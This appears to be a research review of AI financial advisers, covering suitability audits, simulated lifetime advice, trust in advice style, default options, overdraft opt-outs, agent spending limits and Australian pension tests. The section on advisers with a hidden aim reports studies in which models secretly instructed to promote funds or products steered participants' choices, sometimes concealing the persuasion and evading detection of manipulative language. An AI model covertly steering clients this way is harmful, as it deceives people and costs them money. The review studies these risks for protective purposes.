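The correlation between the 2007 and 2009 answers was 0.47. On this method's assumptions, real attitudes therefore account for 47% of the variation in answers, and noise for the rest. Facts such as age and income can predict 21% of the variation. A model that already has those facts needs the answer only for the other 79%, and real attitudes account for 47 − 21 = 26 points of that. The weight that the unpredicted part of the answer deserves is

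(0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

Suppose the facts suggest that a client would choose level 2 on the four-level scale, but she chooses level 3. The best estimate of her attitude is 2.33. A model that recommends 24 points more in shares for each full level should recommend only about 8 points more for her than for a client at level 2.

To test whether the models were already discounting the answer, the researchers told them that people almost always gave the same answer when asked again. Five of the seven models responded to the answer about as strongly as before, which suggests that they had been treating it as almost fully reliable. The other two, both Claude models, had been discounting it slightly. If these responses are taken as each model's view of how attitude should affect a portfolio, the advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as the answer's reliability could justify.

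That comparison is less certain than the measured changes in advice because it depends on the estimate of reliability. By this method, a model that treats the answer as fully reliable will always move about three times too far, because the answer's weight is 0.33 and 1 / 0.33 is about 3. The estimate of reliability is too low if many people really changed their minds between 2007 and 2009. If the reliability were 0.8, higher than the researchers had seen for any single question about risk, the answer's weight would be 0.75. Six of the models would still move 1.3 to 1.5 times too far, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be roughly right.

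### Asking the client to clarify

A company could try to fix the problem by warning its model that clients' answers change. Bakshi and colleagues told models that about four in ten people choose a different answer a couple of years later. This made most of the models' advice steadier, but mainly by giving more weight to age and moving everyone towards a middling portfolio. For clients who had said they would take no financial risk, the average recommended allocation to shares rose from 4% to 22%. If such a client meant what she said, the advice went against her answer, even though only she could know how much risk she was willing to take.

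Adding the client's answers to three questions about particular investments did not help much either. The advice varied less from one response to the next, but it also varied less from client to client and became more cautious.

The researchers then had the adviser ask the client about conflicting answers, much as ESMA's guidance recommends. For 200 households, they showed the models a previous answer and a new one that was one level away. The adviser asked whether the difference was a deliberate change, a misunderstanding or a sign of uncertainty. In one version, the client replied that she had misunderstood the statements and her earlier answer still held. In another, she said she had changed her mind. A good adviser would disregard the new answer in the first case and follow it in the second.

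| Average change in recommended shares, in percentage points | New answer was a mistake | Client had changed her mind |
|---|---|---|
| Advice given at once | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| Advice given with a warning about unreliable answers | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| Advice given after one clarifying question | 1.9 | 36.8 |

The warning reduced the models' response to mistakes and to real changes equally, because it gave them no way to tell the two apart. The question almost eliminated their response to mistakes and slightly strengthened their response to real changes. The question worked for all seven models. Putting the question and reply into a single prompt worked almost as well, so the benefit came from the information rather than the conversation.

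This test was close to a best case because the researchers wrote both the question and the replies. It does not show whether a model would ask the question without being prompted, or how well it would handle a vague reply. A real client may not know whether she has changed her mind. The question also depends on comparison with an earlier answer, which a new client has not given.

A firm could ask a new client about risk in several ways and average the answers. By a standard formula, using three equally good questions instead of one would raise reliability from 0.47 to 0.73. The researchers did not test this, but three short questions would fit easily into even the lighter British process.

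### Testing advice without knowing the right portfolio

Both audits tested advice without deciding the right portfolio for anyone. Ross and Lo assumed that suitable advice should depend on more than one fact about the client. Bakshi and colleagues assumed that a person should get similar advice each time unless their circumstances or preferences change. Experts can accept both assumptions while disagreeing about how much a 45-year-old should hold in shares. A regulator could therefore use these tests even where it would struggle to grade a single recommendation. The tests are also cheap. Bakshi and colleagues spent about $98 on model fees for their main audit and its checks, so a firm could repeat the test every time it changed its model.

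Bad advice could still pass one of these tests. An adviser who told everyone to hold 50% in shares would give the same advice when a client's answer changed. Bakshi and colleagues guard against this by also comparing how much the advice changes with how much it differs between clients. A model could also get a low FC by using every fact in the profile but applying some of them backwards, for example by recommending more shares to people who need their money soon. A reviewer would also have to check that the advice changes in the right direction, perhaps by shortening a client's time horizon from 20 years to three and seeing whether the model recommends fewer shares.

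The audits did not measure harm, because nobody invested any money on the advice. The amounts at stake are large. If shares return 6 percentage points a year more than safe investments, as in the Canadian calculation, moving 30% of a portfolio into or out of shares changes its expected return by 1.8 points a year. But a client with fewer shares gives up expected growth in exchange for smaller losses in a bad year, so a lower expected return is not simply a loss. Nobody knows, either, which of her two answers was closer to what she wanted. To measure the harm, researchers would have to simulate clients' financial lives or follow what people did with the advice, which could take decades for a pension.

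Long conversations also remain largely untested. Apart from the one scripted exchange, both audits gave the model a complete profile in a single message. Over a longer conversation, a model might improve its advice by asking about a debt the client had forgotten to mention, or make it less consistent by following whatever she had said most recently. Suitability rules require the adviser to ask for missing facts, and these audits did not test whether a model would.

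A client who doesn't state her attitude to risk leaves the model to assume one. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, had three models from 2024 fill in Charles Schwab's questionnaire as if they were investors. GPT-4o's answers were typical of a moderately aggressive investor, and Gemini's and Llama's were typical of a moderate one. Answering as an investor is a different task from advising one, but if models make similar assumptions when they give advice, a saver who leaves out her attitude to risk could get a different portfolio depending on which chatbot she uses.

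## How ordinary users question AI advisers and judge the answers

The suitability audits gave each model a complete client profile, but few savers would write one. Most type a few sentences, leave out much of what an adviser would want to know, and then have to decide whether the answer is any good.

For *AI Financial Advice*, researchers at MIT and Stanford asked 1,000 US adults to write to a language model for advice and received 952 usable responses. Each person described their finances and asked how much to spend over the coming year and how to invest. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and the two questions averaged 27 words each. Only 34% of the descriptions gave an amount in dollars.

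### A simulated lifetime of AI advice

To find out where the answers would lead, the researchers simulated 1,000 people who start work at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and live to 90 at most. Each simulated year has four steps:

1. The program picks a message from a real respondent of similar age, income and employment, and replaces the figures in it with the simulated person's own.
2. GPT-5.2 replies in 200 words or fewer.
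3. A second model turns the reply into dollar amounts to spend, save and invest.
4. The program draws the year's pay, job changes and market returns at random, which gives the person's finances for the next year.

One simulated 26-year-old earned $68,810 before tax and had saved $24,380. The question put to GPT-5.2 was how to enjoy life more without sacrificing savings. GPT-5.2 suggested an emergency fund of three to six months' expenses, automatic investments of 15% to 25% of pay, and a separate account for fun. The second model converted this advice into $44,378 of spending, $5,400 for safe assets and $12,445 for diversified share funds.

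Following such advice would bring most people closer to what economists recommend. A third of the respondents owned no shares, and more than a fifth of every age group had less than $10,000 in financial assets. In the simulation, nearly everyone owned shares, mostly through diversified funds, and virtually everyone had more than $10,000 by age 30. They also held a smaller proportion in shares after about 45, in line with life cycle theory.

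These gains depend on people following the advice every year from the age of 22. The researchers calculated that if the respondents followed it only once, starting from their actual finances, the proportion who owned shares would rise by only 5 to 10 percentage points, and the average allocation to shares by about 5 points. Even these estimates may be too high, since clients in the German trial of free advice carried out less than a fifth of the recommendations.

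The advice was weaker on finer points. It recommended saving so much that, in the standard economic model, it would suit only people who value next year's spending about 3% more than this year's. Economists usually assume people value it less, though the researchers suggest a high target could make sense if people tend to fall short of it. The AI model also relied on rules of thumb. Of the saving rates it recommended, 31% were multiples of 10%, and it almost never recommended that retired people withdraw more than 4% of their savings in a year.

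When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and the advice led them to cut their spending by about as much, even if they had plenty of savings. The advice also rarely included rebalancing, which robo-advisers do automatically. It typically suggested where to put new savings and left existing investments unchanged.

Some of these faults came from the questions. The researchers wrote their own message, which listed all of a person's finances and asked for professional advice based on life cycle planning. With this message, the recommended saving became more reasonable and people cut their spending less after losing a job, but rebalancing did not improve. A saver could copy such a message from a website, but she would first have to know that her own was incomplete.

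Sending the same message again also changed the answer. Over five tries, the recommended allocation to shares had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points for the median person, or £6,500 on a £100,000 pension. GPT-5.2 is no longer a current model, but Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra showed similar patterns.

### Different advice for different groups

The researchers then repeated the simulation using messages from one group of respondents at a time. They kept pay, job losses and market returns the same, so any difference in wealth had to come from the messages and the model's replies.

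| Who wrote the messages | Average wealth at 60, compared with everyone else's messages | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong | 4.1% lower | 1.6 points less in shares |
| People who had not used AI for financial advice | 5.7% lower | Less saving |
| Women | 4.1% lower | 2.9 points less in shares |

People who know little about finance may have the most to gain from a good adviser, but their messages led to advice that left them with fewer shares, though holding fewer shares is not always worse.

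The gap between men and women could arise because women ask different questions, or because the model answers the same question differently when told that a woman is asking. To separate these causes, the researchers added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random to the 83% of messages that did not reveal the writer's gender, so some messages written by men were labeled as written by women, and vice versa.

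Among messages with the same label, the model recommended putting 0.96 percentage points less into diversified share funds when the writer was a woman than when the writer was a man. Among messages by writers of the same gender, the label "I am a woman" lowered the recommended allocation by another 0.54 points. About two-thirds of the total 1.50-point difference therefore came from what people wrote, and one-third from how the model treated the label. This split applies to a single year's advice about diversified funds, not to the 4.1% gap in wealth at 60.

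Men wrote more about stocks and investment strategies, and women more about debt and safe savings products. Some of the difference in advice may therefore be right, since someone with expensive debts often should invest less. The effect of the gender label is harder to defend, because nothing else in the message had changed. The model may be using gender as a rough guide to people's attitudes to risk, but it could ask about those directly. Labels for race had no clear effect.

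On a £100,000 pension, 0.54 points is only £540, far less than a changed answer about risk could move. But a woman could not detect the £540 difference from her own conversation, because she would need to see the model's answer to a man who sent the same message. The experiment also did not test subtler clues to gender, such as details a chatbot has stored from earlier conversations.

### How the adviser's manner affects trust

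A client can judge whether a reply is clear more easily than whether it is right. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) tested how much the writing matters by giving 285 US adults short stories about people facing financial decisions, such as how to deal with credit card debt or whether to buy travel insurance. Each story came with advice written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or an online community. The recommendation and the main facts were the same in all three styles. Some participants saw the matching source label, some saw a wrong one and some saw none.

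When participants compared all three versions, 47% ranked the planner's style first, 29% the online community's and 24% the AI assistant's. Among people who saw no label, 48% ranked the planner's style first. Most participants said they had looked for clear reasoning and text that was easy to read, and only 7% said the source had influenced them.

The favourite version was a chatbot's answer that the researchers had reworded, not one written by a planner. A company could get the same effect by telling its model to write like a planner. An "Expert" label also made people think the source knew more, whether or not the label was true. Participants who felt they understood AI well rated the source as more knowledgeable than other participants did.

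The participants judged advice for invented people, and the researchers asked only whether they would trust it and feel comfortable following it. Every version made the same recommendation, so the experiment could not show whether a professional style would keep people from noticing bad advice.

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) compared advisers of different quality. They recruited 64 people at a university, 60 of whom gave valid data, and asked them to play invented investors, such as someone who wanted steady dividends. Each participant told a chatbot what the investor wanted, then discussed four companies with it and ranked them. The researchers compared this ranking with a financial expert's ranking for the same investor, using a score of 1 if the two matched, 0 if they were unrelated, and −1 if one was the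 reverse of the other.

Participants scored 0.11 on average with an adviser that ignored the investor's wishes and 0.31 with one that used them. With the second adviser, the average was 0.48 when the chatbot had understood most of the investor's wishes, but −0.23 when it had not, which is worse than ranking the companies at random. Some misunderstandings arose because participants confused investment terms, and others because the chatbot recorded preferences that nobody had expressed.

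The participants barely noticed the difference in quality. They found the two advisers about equally trustworthy and useful, although they thought the better one gave them more of the knowledge they needed. The test had only 29 people, so it could have missed a modest difference in trust. But the result fits the Australian review of human advisers, in which most clients who received poor advice thought it was good.

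Another 31 participants compared a cheerful, extroverted chatbot with a careful, conscientious one. The extroverted chatbot used more positive language and tended to overlook the drawbacks of an investment. Participants were more willing to use it again (5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for the conscientious one), but they scored only 0.12 after talking to it, compared with 0.26 after talking to the conscientious one.

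Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that a friendly manner can lead people to trust worse advice. The evidence that people preferred the friendly manner is reasonable, but the evidence that the advice was worse is weak, because with 31 people ranking four companies each, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. The experiment also used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that is far less capable than today's chatbots. Newer models should make fewer mistakes, but clients may be no better at spotting those that remain.

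### AI advisers with a hidden aim

None of these models had instructions to sell anything, yet 7% of the replies in the life-cycle study recommended products from the fund company Vanguard. Fewer than 3% of respondents had named a specific fund or share. A company that took money for such recommendations could add them without making its advice look unusual.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested how far a model with a secret goal could move people's investments. About 3,300 people in Britain, the United States and India divided a hypothetical sum between two invented funds, one holding large, established companies and the other holding riskier young ones. Participants chose a split, discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro and then chose again. The model had instructions to promote one fund without revealing this goal.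 A comparison group read cards that argued for one fund instead of talking to the model.

The table covers people who had at first put most of their money in the other fund.

| What participants saw | Moved most of their money to the promoted fund |
|---|---|
| Cards arguing for the fund | 153 of 435 (35%) |
| AI told to promote the fund but not to deceive | 314 of 504 (62%) |
| AI told to promote the fund with manipulative tactics | 327 of 502 (65%) |

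The small difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, so the model did not need the manipulative tactics to change people's minds. The researchers counted such tactics only in a separate set of conversations about public policy. In those conversations, 30% of the model's messages contained a manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to fear, when it was told to use them, compared with 9% when it was not. The model was about equally persuasive either way. A reviewer who searched an adviser's conversations for manipulative language could therefore miss a bias that was moving clients' money.

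Most people did not seem to suspect the model. Participants in both AI groups gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 5 when asked whether its main priority had been to help them make the best decision for themselves.

The cards were one-sided too, so this experiment compares a biased conversation with biased written material, not with neutral advice. The promoted fund was sometimes the more sensible choice. Participants could invest a real bonus in their chosen strategy, but the bonus was only about a dollar.

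*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured more directly how often people moved to a worse option. The study randomly assigned 233 people to AI agents that advised on either hypothetical purchases or emotional problems. Each purchase had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that did far more than the buyer needed. People switched to a harmful option in 28% of cases with a neutral agent and in 61% with an agent that secretly aimed to sell one. The paper's abstract gives these figures as 36% and 62%.

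Another agent had the same hidden aim plus a list of established psychological tactics. It did no better, at 60%, and 29% of the people who used it for purchases mentioned an ulterior motive without prompting, compared with 13% for the agent without the list. Even so, 79% said the agent with the list was helpful, and 87% said the same of the agent without it. A company that wanted to steer its clients would thus have had little reason to add the tactics.

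Nobody in this experiment spent any money, and buying a product is simpler than choosing a pension fund. People might take more care with their own savings, but they would have more trouble recognising the bad option.

### Warnings and "Sponsored" labels

The largest test of a commercial warning gave people a real choice, though one with little at stake. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular e-book readers pick an e-book to receive. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used a search engine, and others used a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

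| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

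The accuracy scores are low mainly because people who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot without a warning said they had noticed any. Those who did notice were usually right about which books it had promoted. Hiding the persuasion made the chatbot less effective, but people still chose sponsored books roughly twice as often as they would have at random.

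Before they started, people saw a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and labels then marked those products. The warning and labels together reduced the share who chose a sponsored book by less than 6 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. People who used the search engine, which had no labels, chose sponsored books far less often. The chatbot's attempts to persuade these readers affected their choices much more than disclosure did.

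They also had some reason to ignore the labels. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse than the others on average, and people lost nothing by choosing one they liked the sound of. A saver who ignores the same label on an expensive fund could lose thousands of pounds.

However, participants who saw the warning do not seem to have fully understood it. All participants could swap their book for $1, and the researchers offered the swap again after explaining the experiment and naming the sponsored books. The share who kept their book then fell by about 5 percentage points in all three groups with a persuasive chatbot. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the warning and the labels from the start, so some of them apparently learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

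Salvi and colleagues found no clear differences between the five models, which suggests that the result does not depend on one company's model. Newer models have since replaced all five, and the researchers could not test whether later models would be more persuasive or more likely to refuse such instructions.

A disclosure worked better in an experiment on political persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested different disclosures on people in Britain who talked to the same chatbot. Some saw an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner during it. Others were told that the chatbot intended to persuade them, which reduced persuasion. The label followed the approach of the European Union's AI Act, which since August 2026 has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI. A client who learns only that her adviser is an AI still does not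 know whether it is trying to sell her something.

It isn't clear why this disclosure worked when the warning about books did little. People may defend a political opinion more firmly than a preference for one book over another. Someone who asks for financial advice may be more like the book buyers, because she often has no firm opinion to defend. Neither experiment offered people an investment, so we still don't know how much a warning would protect a saver from a chatbot that earns commission.

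## Default options in pensions, bank overdrafts and AI agents

A warning helps a client only if she understands it and acts on it. A default option takes effect if she makes no choice, so it can protect her even if she doesn't understand her options. For example, her employer might pay part of her wages into a diversified pension fund unless she objects. She then saves and invests sensibly without having to judge a fund, and she can still choose something else.

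However, someone has to make that judgement for her. A default protects her only if that person chose well and nobody persuades her to opt out.

### Automatic enrolment

Many American employers offer a 401(k) plan, a pension account that staff and often the employer pay into. Most used to enroll only staff who signed up. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a company that began enrolling new staff automatically and found that far more of them took part. Many also kept the company's default, which put 3% of their pay into a low-risk money market fund, although few earlier employees had chosen that rate and fund together. Madrian and Shea attribute this to inertia and to employees treating the default as investment advice.

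*Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) helps explain the inertia through an experiment in Afghanistan that randomly assigned employees to different versions of a savings account linked to their salaries. Automatic enrolment raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as adding 50% to employees' savings would have. The researchers concluded that people put off decisions with distant benefits, and that thinking through different savings plans takes effort. A default spares clients that effort, which is most useful to those who would struggle to choose well.

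Pension defaults raise long-run savings less than early results suggested. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine American companies that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. It compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. The estimated average increase in saving was 2.6% of income using a method similar to that of earlier researchers, but only 0.6% after allowing for what employees did later. For someone earning $50,000, that is $300 a year instead of $1,300.

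Part of the gap arose because employees who had to sign up themselves gradually caught up. Many people also left their jobs before earning the right to keep their employer's contributions, and leavers cashed out 42% of the money in their accounts. The automatic increases also did less than expected. In a larger sample of 21 plans, only 43% of employees accepted the first increase.

*Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025), which used data from more than 100 American plans and a British survey, also found that much of the extra saving from automatic enrolment seen at 12 months had faded by 36 months. But automatic enrolment made savings considerably less unequal, so it seems to have most helped people who would otherwise have saved little. Some people borrowed to fund part of the extra saving, according to a review by Reuter.

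These pension defaults worked well while employees did nothing. They were weakest when people changed jobs, because people who left had to make a new decision and could take the cash.

### Who chooses the default investment

The money market fund in Madrian and Shea's study was safe from year to year but a poor investment for a pension held for 40 years. Employers still had a reason to choose such funds, because an employee is unlikely to sue over a fund that never loses value.

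A US Department of Labor rule changed this in 2007 by protecting employers from liability for losses in a default investment if they use an approved type. One approved type is the target-date fund, which moves from shares to bonds as the employee nears retirement. Employers can also use a balanced fund or a professionally managed account, but a money market fund generally qualifies only for an employee's first 120 days. The employer must tell employees about the default and let them move their money elsewhere. It remains responsible for choosing the fund carefully and monitoring it.

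The rule moves the hard decision from the employee to someone better able to make it. An employer with 1,000 staff can pay an expert to compare funds once, and official tests of pension funds can check the result.

Other defaults suit the company that sets them. For three years, for example, Ally recommended its robo-advice account with 30% in cash by default. Mills reports that British savers keep £300 billion in low-interest accounts. Many have probably just left their money where it was, which is profitable for their banks.

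### How banks persuaded customers to give up overdraft protection

In 2010 American regulators tried to use a default to curb debit card overdrafts, which made banks a lot of money. Most banks had been letting customers overspend with their debit cards and then charging them a fee. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) cites a study of banks in 2006 in which the typical debit card overdraft was about $20 and the typical fee was $27. If the customer repaid the overdraft after a week, that fee was equivalent to an annual interest rate of more than 7,000%. About 14% of customers overdrew at least five times a year, and they paid over 90% of the fees.

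The new rule let banks charge for overdrafts on cash withdrawals and one-off card purchases only if the customer had agreed in advance. Otherwise, the bank would usually decline the transaction without charging a fee. The rule did not cover cheques or regular bills. Regulators cited the research on automatic enrolment and expected most people to stay with the default.

Most customers kept the protection, but those who had overdrawn most often were the most likely to give it up. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, collected data from several large banks for its *Study of Overdraft Programs* (2013). The figures below come from that study and include payments that a bank returned unpaid.

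| Overdrafts in the first half of 2010 | Share of all accounts | Had agreed to the fees by the end of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 11.3% |
| 1 to 3 | 10.3% | 27.1% |
| 4 to 10 | 5.6% | 34.6% |
| More than 10 | 3.1% | 44.7% |

In 2011, bank customers who had agreed to be charged for overdrafts paid an average of $196 in overdraft and related fees, compared with $28 for those who had not. Much of this difference arises because people who often overdraw, and so pay more under any rule, were more likely to agree. Low, Nagypál and colleagues (2017), in *Data Point*, made a fairer comparison by looking only at accounts with more than ten overdrafts or returned payments a year. In this group, the typical customer who had agreed had only four more overdrafts a year than the typical customer who had not, but paid 13 more fees. At the 2011 average of $30 to $35 per fee, the extra fees come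 to $390 to $455 a year.

The default protected the people who kept it, including more than half of the heaviest overdrafters, but many others it was meant for gave it up. Willis cites an estimate that banks' total overdraft revenue fell by less than 15%.

Some customers may have wanted the overdrafts. The CFPB said its figures could reflect customers' preferences, banks' marketing or both. Its later report, *Overdraft and Nonsufficient Fund Fees*, finds that some people appear to use overdrafts often and intentionally. But preferences are unlikely to explain the large differences between banks. Among the heaviest overdrafters, an average of 65.6% agreed to overdrafts at the two banks with the highest agreement rates, compared with 16.2% at the two with the lowest.

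Willis describes how banks persuaded customers to accept overdraft coverage. They phoned frequent overdrafters at home and stationed staff beside cash machines. Some blocked customers from online banking until they clicked yes or no, and forms for new accounts could also require an answer, so these customers no longer had a default. One bank's advertisement read "Don't lose your ATM & Debit Card Overdraft Protection", which implied that customers were safer with coverage that charged them fees. A bank employee said that almost everyone agreed once they heard that agreeing would keep their account exactly as it was.

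Many customers misunderstood what they were agreeing to when they accepted overdraft coverage. In a survey by the Center for Responsible Lending, which campaigns against overdraft fees, 60% of those who had accepted said they did so partly to avoid a charge for declined card payments, though there was no such charge. Almost half said they accepted partly to stop the marketing. In a survey by the Pew Center on the States, over half of the people who had paid an overdraft fee in the past year did not believe they had agreed to the coverage.

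### When a default holds

Willis compares the two cases and concludes that a default is likely to fail when a firm has a strong reason to oppose it and can reach the client, and the client finds the choice confusing and has no settled preference. Employees choosing a pension were just as confused and unsure as bank customers. But pension companies generally earn more when more people enrol, so nobody was trying to talk employees out of enrolling.

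Confusion can therefore keep a client in the default if she is left alone, but make her easier to persuade if someone urges her to leave it. *Rethinking Nudge* (Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, 2021) makes a related theoretical argument that when learning about a choice is difficult, some people leave the default without learning enough to know whether they should.

Firms can persuade people to leave a default even when they do not run it. Sweden put part of each worker's pension contributions into a low-cost fund unless the worker chose another. The government processed workers' choices itself, but fund companies advertised heavily, and those with the most expensive funds were very successful at drawing people away. The government had also encouraged people to choose for themselves, which helped the advertisers.

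A default is most likely to hold when the firm that talks to the client does not profit from its removal. American credit card companies also needed customers' consent before charging them for exceeding their credit limits. But the law in effect capped these charges at about $35 a month, and most companies decided that persuading customers to consent was not worth the cost.

### An adviser that can ask again

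The banks had to pay people to make the phone calls and stand beside the cash machines, so they concentrated on the customers who paid the most fees. An AI agent can make the same pitch to every client for almost nothing. A company could therefore profit from persuading clients to give up a default, even if it earns only a few pounds from each.

The agent can also choose when to suggest changing a default. Suppose a client wants to buy a share that is rising quickly, and her weekly limit blocks the order. The agent can offer to raise the limit while she is still annoyed, and if she refuses, it can offer again the next time an order is blocked. It may have a record from earlier conversations that she worries about missing out. Mills lists personalised manipulation among the risks of AI in finance.

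In the e-book experiment described earlier, people chose sponsored books far more often after talking to a persuasive chatbot than after using a search engine. The participants were not giving up a safeguard on their savings, so the effect on a spending limit could be smaller. It could also be larger, because few people have as firm a view on what their weekly limit should be as they do on which books they like.

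A regulator could ban agents from suggesting that clients loosen their limits, and require clients to make the change themselves on a separate settings page. Willis doubts that such rules would suffice, because firms found ways around the overdraft rules and American free speech law restricts what regulators can do about marketing. Removing the profit may work better, as it did with credit cards. A company that charges the same fee no matter how often its agent trades has less reason to want a higher limit.

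Another approach is to make the protection compulsory at first. For some American mortgages, the lender must collect property tax and insurance with the monthly payment, and the borrower can opt out only after a set period, originally one year and now five. Before this rule, lenders left these costs out to make a loan look cheaper. By the time the borrower can opt out, the lender has already made the sale and no longer gains from doing this. Similarly, if nobody could raise an AI agent's spending limit for the first year, the seller could not persuade a client to raise it while signing up.

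### Default limits on an AI agent

Suppose an agent manages £20,000 for a client. By default, it can move 2% of the starting balance each week without her approval, and she reviews the account every four weeks. The agent can move £400 a week, or up to £1,600 between reviews. If it put all £1,600 into an investment that became worthless, she would lose 8% of her money. If it put the same amount into a fund that fell by a quarter, she would lose £400.

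The £1,600 is a true maximum only if the agent cannot borrow to invest, because losses on borrowed money can exceed the amount it moves. The bank or broker holding the money should also enforce the limit, so that a faulty agent cannot exceed it.

The client might also forget a review, in which case the agent can move £3,200 before the next one. A better default would pause the agent until she has looked at the account, so that her money stays where it is if she does nothing.

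Even regular reviews would catch only some problems. She would probably notice £1,600 in the wrong account, but as calculated earlier, she could need a century to detect a fund that costs her 1 percentage point a year. The £400 weekly limit protects her well against sudden losses but hardly at all against slow ones like this. The agent could move all £20,000 into such a fund in 50 weeks without anything looking wrong at a review, and the fund would then cost her about £200 a year.

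Starting clients in a diversified, low-cost fund does more to limit slow losses, provided the agent needs a good reason to move money out. Clients cannot judge that reason, so the provider could let the agent move money freely only among funds that an outside expert has approved.

Requiring a client's approval before each trade stops orders she never wanted, but it doesn't help her recognise a bad recommendation. Repeated requests may also wear her down. Bank customers agreed to overdraft fees partly to stop the marketing, and a client who gets five approval requests a day may turn them off to stop the interruptions. It would be better to ask her rarely, for example only when the agent wants to exceed the weekly limit or buy a new type of investment.

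A waiting period gives the client time to reconsider. In the dice experiments on conflicted advice, far fewer people followed bad advice when they could change their minds after the adviser had left. If a higher limit took effect only after a week, and the agent could not mention it in the meantime, the client would have a similar chance to change her mind. Lower limits and instructions to stop the agent should take effect at once.

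AI companies have already adopted some of these protections. When OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, the agent asked for permission before making a purchase and was trained to refuse bank transfers. Anthropic's browser agent, first tested that August, also asked before buying anything and could not use financial websites. The refusals and the blocked websites were stricter than defaults, because users could not simply turn them off.

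The makers of these general-purpose products had little to gain from a client's trades and could lose a lot from a botched transfer, so judged by who profits, the products' protections were fairly secure. A company that earns money on each trade would have more reason to loosen them, and some brokers now let clients connect AI agents to their accounts.

### Clients who need a different default

The main objection to defaults is that one setting cannot suit everyone, and the people it suits worst may not be the ones who opt out. *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* (Beshears, Guo and colleagues) studied a pension plan that took 12% of employees' pay unless they chose otherwise. This was probably the wrong rate for most of them. Three-quarters had left the default within a year, but those who stayed tended to have lower incomes.

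Laibson, one of the researchers, told the trade publication PLANSPONSOR that poorer American households do not need to save 12% for retirement, because the state pension replaces much of their income, while middle and high earners should save that much. Many of the people who stayed on the default were therefore those who could least afford it.

People can also stay in a default without knowing it. Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter found in *Opt-in or Opt-out?* that when Germany began automatically enrolling low-paid workers in its public pension, participation rose by 23 percentage points, even though most people opted out. The effect was stronger among people who did not know whether they were enrolled. They benefit if the default is right for them, but they are unlikely to correct a wrong one.

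The objection matters less for spending limits than for investments. A client who needs £15,000 for a house deposit can approve that one payment without changing her weekly limit. But a diversified fund is a poor default for someone with £3,000 of credit card debt at 20% interest. She pays £600 a year on the debt, while the same sum in the fund might earn 6%, or £180.

A provider could use several defaults, based on facts that clients can state more reliably than their attitude to risk. Target-date funds already do this with age. Five age groups and two yes-or-no questions, one about expensive debt and one about whether the client needs the money within five years, would give 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 defaults. The default for a client with expensive credit card debt would pay off that debt first.

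A language model could go further and write a separate default for every client. These defaults might fit each client better, but they would lose much of what makes a default useful. An expert can check 20 defaults in advance, and a client can rely on that check without understanding it. If a model writes a default for her alone, she receives a recommendation that she cannot judge and follows it without having made a choice.

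## Review by third parties: pension tests, paid auditors and second AI systems

Experts can check much more than a short list of defaults. In third-party review, someone other than the client or adviser checks the advice or the product. One competent reviewer can protect millions of people, but most clients can't judge the reviewer either, so they depend on the reviewer being able to detect bad advice and having no reason to hide it.

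### Australia's annual pension test

Australian employers must pay part of each worker's earnings into a pension fund. Workers who don't choose a product usually go into a default one, called a MySuper product. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) has tested MySuper products every year since 2021, and since 2023 it has also tested many of the products that members choose.

APRA compares each product with a benchmark based on the fund's own investment plan. *Proposed changes to the Superannuation Performance Test* (Marquet and Allen, 2026) explains that the benchmark is the ten-year return of a hypothetical portfolio that holds the same mix of assets through market indices. APRA also compares the product's latest administration fee with the median for similar products, and combines the two differences. A product fails if the result is below minus 0.5 percentage points a year.

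Suppose a fund planned to hold 70% shares and 30% bonds over ten years in which the share index returned 8% a year and the bond index 3%. The benchmark is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5%. The fund earned 6.1% a year, 0.4 points below the benchmark. It also charges 0.40% for administration, 0.14 points above the median of 0.26%. Together these gaps give a result of −0.54, and the fund fails the test.

The fund then has 28 days to write to its members, according to APRA's *Your Future, Your Super Frequently Asked Questions*. Regulations prescribe the form of the letter, which must suggest that members consider moving their money. If the product fails again the next year, the fund cannot accept new members into it until the product passes a later test.

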